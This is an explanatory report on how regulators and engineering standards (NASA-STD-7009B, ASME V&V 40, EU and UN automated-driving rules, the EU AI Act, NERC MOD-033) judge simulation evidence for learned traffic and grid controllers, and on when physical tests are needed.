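NASA developed its standard after the loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003. The current edition is NASA's *Standard for Models and Simulations* (2024), also known as NASA-STD-7009B. An assessor first rates how bad the outcome could be if the decision is wrong, from negligible to catastrophic, which includes a death. The assessor then rates how much the decision depends on the simulation. The simulation's influence is "controlling" if there is no other information, and "negligible" if there are ample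 tests of the real system in its real environment. Together, the two ratings determine how strictly a project should follow the standard:

| Influence of the simulation | Negligible consequence | Minor | Moderate | Significant | Catastrophic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controlling | Optional | Discretionary | Full | Full | Full |
| Significant | Optional | Discretionary | Discretionary | Full | Full |
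| Moderate | Optional | Discretionary | Discretionary | Discretionary | Full |
| Minor | Optional | Optional | Optional | Discretionary | Discretionary |
| Negligible | Optional | Optional | Optional | Optional | Discretionary |

The medical standard from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), *Assessing Credibility of Computational Modeling through Verification and Validation* (2018), or V&V 40, follows the same reasoning. The engineer writes down the question and the context of use, meaning the exact role the model will play in answering it. The more the answer depends on the model, and the worse a mistake would be, the stronger the validation has to be. SimuTech Group's *New ASME V&V 40 Standard for Medical Devices Released* explains that the standard also covers applicability, which is how relevant the validation tests are to that context of use. A traffic model validated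 under a fixed signal plan could be accurate in those tests but have low applicability to a learned controller, which would use different timings.

In a worked example from ASME (2026), engineers use a simulation to identify which size of a knee implant part is likely to do worst in a fatigue test. Because the simulation helps decide what to test physically, a mistake in it matters less than if it replaced the test. A city could similarly simulate thousands of combinations of traffic and detector faults, then run the worst ones on a real signal cabinet.

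### A claim about delay and a claim about crashes

Suppose a supplier tells a city that its learned controller will shorten delays at an intersection without causing more crashes, and offers simulation results for both claims.

For the first claim, the city might ask whether the controller will cut average peak delay by at least 5%. A wrong answer would have minor consequences, because drivers would wait longer for a few weeks and the city would then go back to its old signal plan. If the simulation is the only evidence, NASA's table makes the full standard discretionary. If the city had also done some testing of the controller on the street, the simulation would have only a minor influence, and the standard would become optional.

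The claim also determines how accurate the simulator has to be. Suppose the city has measured an average delay of 60 seconds under the present signals, and the simulator predicts 54 with the new controller. The claim is true if the real delay with the new controller is 57 seconds or less, so the simulator can underestimate the delay by up to three seconds. The city can check the simulator's error by varying the present green times within safe limits and comparing simulated with measured delays.

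NASA grades such checks from 0 to 4. Level 2 requires a good match with a similar system, which here could be another intersection. Level 3 requires a match with the real system in a representative environment, for all important outputs and across much of the system's operating range. Level 4 requires a match in the real operating environment across the whole range. Varying the green times might bring the delay model to level 3 if the variations cover most of what the new controller would do.

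The crash claim is much harder to support. A wrong answer could kill someone, so the consequence is catastrophic. The standard would not be optional even if the simulation had negligible influence, and it would apply in full if the influence were moderate or greater.

The simulator may also fail at level 1, which requires the concept behind the model to suit the question. In SUMO's default settings, drivers brake in time to avoid rear-end crashes, so the model can't show whether a controller causes more of them. NASA does not allow a higher level until a model has passed this one. The crash model would therefore stay at level 0 however many measured travel times it matched, although the same software might be at level 3 for delay.

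The supplier could break the crash claim into parts that are easier to test. Technicians can check on the real cabinet that the conflict monitor stops conflicting greens and that pedestrians always get their minimum crossing time. Simulation can help show that queues stay off a nearby highway when detectors fail. Only experience on real roads can show whether the new timings lead more drivers to brake late or run red lights, and measuring the effect on deaths would take far more hours than a trial can provide.

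NASA's scheme can give too much weight to a second traffic simulator that shares the first one's assumptions. If the only evidence comes from one simulator, its influence is rated controlling. Credible results from a second simulator lower that rating to significant. For a decision that risks minor injuries, application of the standard then changes from full to discretionary. But SUMO and CityFlow both build on the Krauß rule, so agreement between them may reflect a shared mistake. An assessor would have to decide that the second result is not credible as independent evidence, and the table alone would not prompt that decision.

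NASA also warns against combining the scores for different factors. A simulator might have flawless code (level 4 for verification) but no comparison with reality (level 0 for validation). Its average of 2 would make it look moderately trustworthy, even though it has only been shown to solve its equations correctly.

### What must happen on a real road

Automated vehicles have the most developed legal rules on simulated evidence. In the European Union, an authority has to approve a vehicle design before the manufacturer can sell it. Regulation 2022/1426, issued by the European Commission, governs this approval for fully automated vehicles. It allows simulations, track tests and road tests, but approval can't rest on simulation alone. The authority must carry out or witness a minimum set of physical tests, including these where they fit the vehicle's intended use:

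- The vehicle keeps to its lane for at least five minutes, with another vehicle close beside it and a swerving one ahead.
- It avoids a pedestrian dummy crossing at 5 km/h and a cyclist dummy crossing at 15 km/h.
- It avoids hitting a vehicle ahead that brakes to a stop at 6 m/s² or more.
- It does not brake harder than 5 m/s² for something it can safely drive over, such as a manhole lid.
- It handles junctions, roundabouts and temporary roadworks, in tests on public roads.

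Simulation can extend these tests to situations that are hard to stage, but it can't replace them. A manufacturer that uses simulation must write a "simulation handbook" that documents the model's assumptions, the data behind it, its numerical errors and which parameters affect the results most. Guidance from the Commission's Joint Research Centre requires the manufacturer to attach it to the application.

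The manufacturer also has to compare simulated results with physical tests, using measures such as speed, time to collision and the moment braking begins. Suppose a car stops 2.0 meters from the dummy on the track and 2.4 meters from it in the simulation. If the manufacturer had set a tolerance of half a meter, the simulator would pass. But the simulator overstates the gap, so a simulated stop 0.3 meters from a pedestrian could be a collision on the road. The regulation requires safety margins that reflect the model's uncertainty, so the manufacturer could count any simulated stop within half a meter of a pedestrian as a failure.

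The regulation sets no numerical tolerance. The manufacturer proposes and justifies one. The authority reviews the documents and may run physical tests. A weak authority could therefore accept a loose tolerance. The physical tests provide some protection because the authority chooses their parameters, such as vehicle speed and target position.

A few track tests can reveal a vehicle that fails in basic situations or a simulator that is badly wrong about them, but they can't show that the vehicle adds no risk compared with human drivers, which is the regulation's overall goal. After approval, manufacturers must report serious collisions without delay and show every year that the vehicle's safety on the road is consistent with the earlier assessment. The I-24 evaluations also compared forecasts with outcomes, but without a shared unit for safety. An approval rule could prevent that problem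 by specifying the measure in advance.

A March 2026 amendment, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), removed the limit of 1,500 vehicles per type per year for automated valet parking and added tests for that use, but left the simulation rules unchanged. Starting with valet parking is cautious, since the vehicles move at 30 km/h or less in a restricted area.

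### The new UN rules

In June 2026, a UN forum on vehicle standards adopted the first global rules for automated driving (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). One set, Regulation No. 185, is for countries that approve vehicles before sale. The United Nations (2026) notified those countries of the text on July 30. It becomes binding unless more than a fifth of them object within six months, so as of December 2026 it is not yet in force.

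The UN rules depend less on fixed tests than the EU regulation does. According to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), Japan's representative said the rules rely more on the manufacturer's system for managing safety, monitoring of vehicles in service, and a safety case. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

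Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage* quotes the regulation's passages on testing. Assessors must check that virtual, track and real-world tests together cover enough of the conditions the vehicle will meet. The manufacturer must define how it measures coverage and set a target. Real miles can reveal situations that nobody thought to test, so Foretellix, which sells software for measuring coverage, goes too far when it takes the rules to mean that miles driven are not evidence.

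Many simulated tests can also share an error that the coverage figure doesn't reveal. Suppose a manufacturer lists 1,000 combinations of weather, speed and road layout, and covers them all by testing 950 in simulation and 50 on a track. If the simulator overestimates braking on wet roads, every simulated test in the rain is too optimistic. The coverage figure is therefore only as reliable as the comparison between the simulator and the track, and at least some of the 50 track tests need to be on wet roads.

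### Signals and power grids

These vehicle rules don't cover controllers for traffic signals or power grids. The closest European law is the AI Act of 2024, which classes AI as high-risk if it is a safety component in managing road traffic or supplying electricity, gas, heating or water. The Act's definition of a safety component includes any component whose failure endangers people or property, which seems to cover a signal controller that could back traffic up onto a highway. But the preamble describes safety components of infrastructure more narrowly, as systems that protect people or equipment and are not needed for the infrastructure to function. A supplier could therefore argue that a program that only sets green times doesn't qualify.

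The Act requires developers of high-risk systems to test them before sale against measures and probability thresholds that the developers define in advance. It has no equivalent of the simulation handbook, and it lets developers of infrastructure systems assess their own compliance without an outside body. The developer of a program that directs traffic through an intersection can therefore certify its own compliance, although a carmaker in the EU must let an authority watch its vehicle perform a braking test with a dummy.

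The Act allows real-world testing before sale under a plan approved by a national authority, for up to six months, which can be extended once by another six. Participants must give informed consent, and it must be possible to reverse or disregard the system's decisions. These conditions are hard to apply to traffic lights. Nobody can ask every passing driver for consent, and it isn't clear whether drivers count as participants. An engineer can override the next phase, but can't reverse the effect of a green light once a car has entered the intersection.

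When the Act passed in 2024, most duties for these high-risk uses were due to begin on August 2, 2026. In November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing them to no later than December 2, 2027. Anyone planning a deployment can find the date that applies in the amended text.

North American grid rules concern the models more than the controllers. NERC's reliability standard MOD-033 requires planners to compare their models with the grid's recorded behavior about every two years, both in steady operation and during a disturbance, and to have a procedure for resolving unacceptable differences. The Odessa failures had shown the need for stronger rules on solar, wind and battery plants, and in 2023 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission ordered NERC to write them in Order No. 901, including rules on validating models of those plants.

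These comparisons would make a simulator more trustworthy for training a learned grid controller, but only for conditions that arise under the present controls.

US guidance on AI in operational technology, the equipment and software that run physical processes, is voluntary. The main document is *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published with Australian and other partners in December 2025. It advises operators to keep people responsible for oversight and to build in failsafes, but it doesn't specify how accurate a simulator must be.

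### Who should run the tests, and where

Safety is part of the case against requiring real trials. *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (Dulac-Arnold and colleagues) and *Purpose in the Machine* (Chen and colleagues) both point to the drawbacks of working on live systems. If a rule required detailed validation on real roads, few learned controllers would be used on streets. A trial can also withhold something useful, as the Tennessee Department of Transportation objected on I-24.

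A related argument is that fixed tests can exclude a good design because it works differently. In its comments on the draft UN rules, the American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators (AAMVA, 2026) made a narrower point, supporting performance-based requirements over prescriptive ones.

The European Commission's Regulation 2022/1426 does not accept simulated evidence alone and requires an authority to conduct or witness physical tests. NASA similarly argues for outside reviewers because they are more likely to be unbiased, and its highest level of technical review requires them to reproduce the validation results themselves. Stefano Ammirati of the international motoring federation FIA welcomed the UN rules on automated driving systems but cautioned against treating them as "the definitive validation of this technology" (FIA, *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems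 Adopted*, 2026).

Regulators are still negotiating how far simulation may replace physical tests for other vehicle equipment. At a UN workshop summarized by GlobalAutoRegs, the UK and the European Commission presented one proposal, and OICA, the international association of carmakers, presented another. The unresolved issues include how qualified the authorities must be, what levels of credibility to require and how large the safety margins should be.

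Much of the dispute confuses who runs a test with whether it takes place on a live system. Safety is a good reason to limit live trials, but not to let a supplier assess its own controller. An outside assessor could wait until the supplier has finalized its control policy, then choose the traffic, weather and detector faults and run them in the supplier's simulator. This would put nobody at risk, and the supplier could not have trained on the test.

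The assessor would still need measurements from the street to check the simulator itself. A live trial could then start at one intersection, with the cabinet's hard limits active and the old signal plan ready to take over. Before the trial, the city and the assessor should agree in writing on what result would end it.
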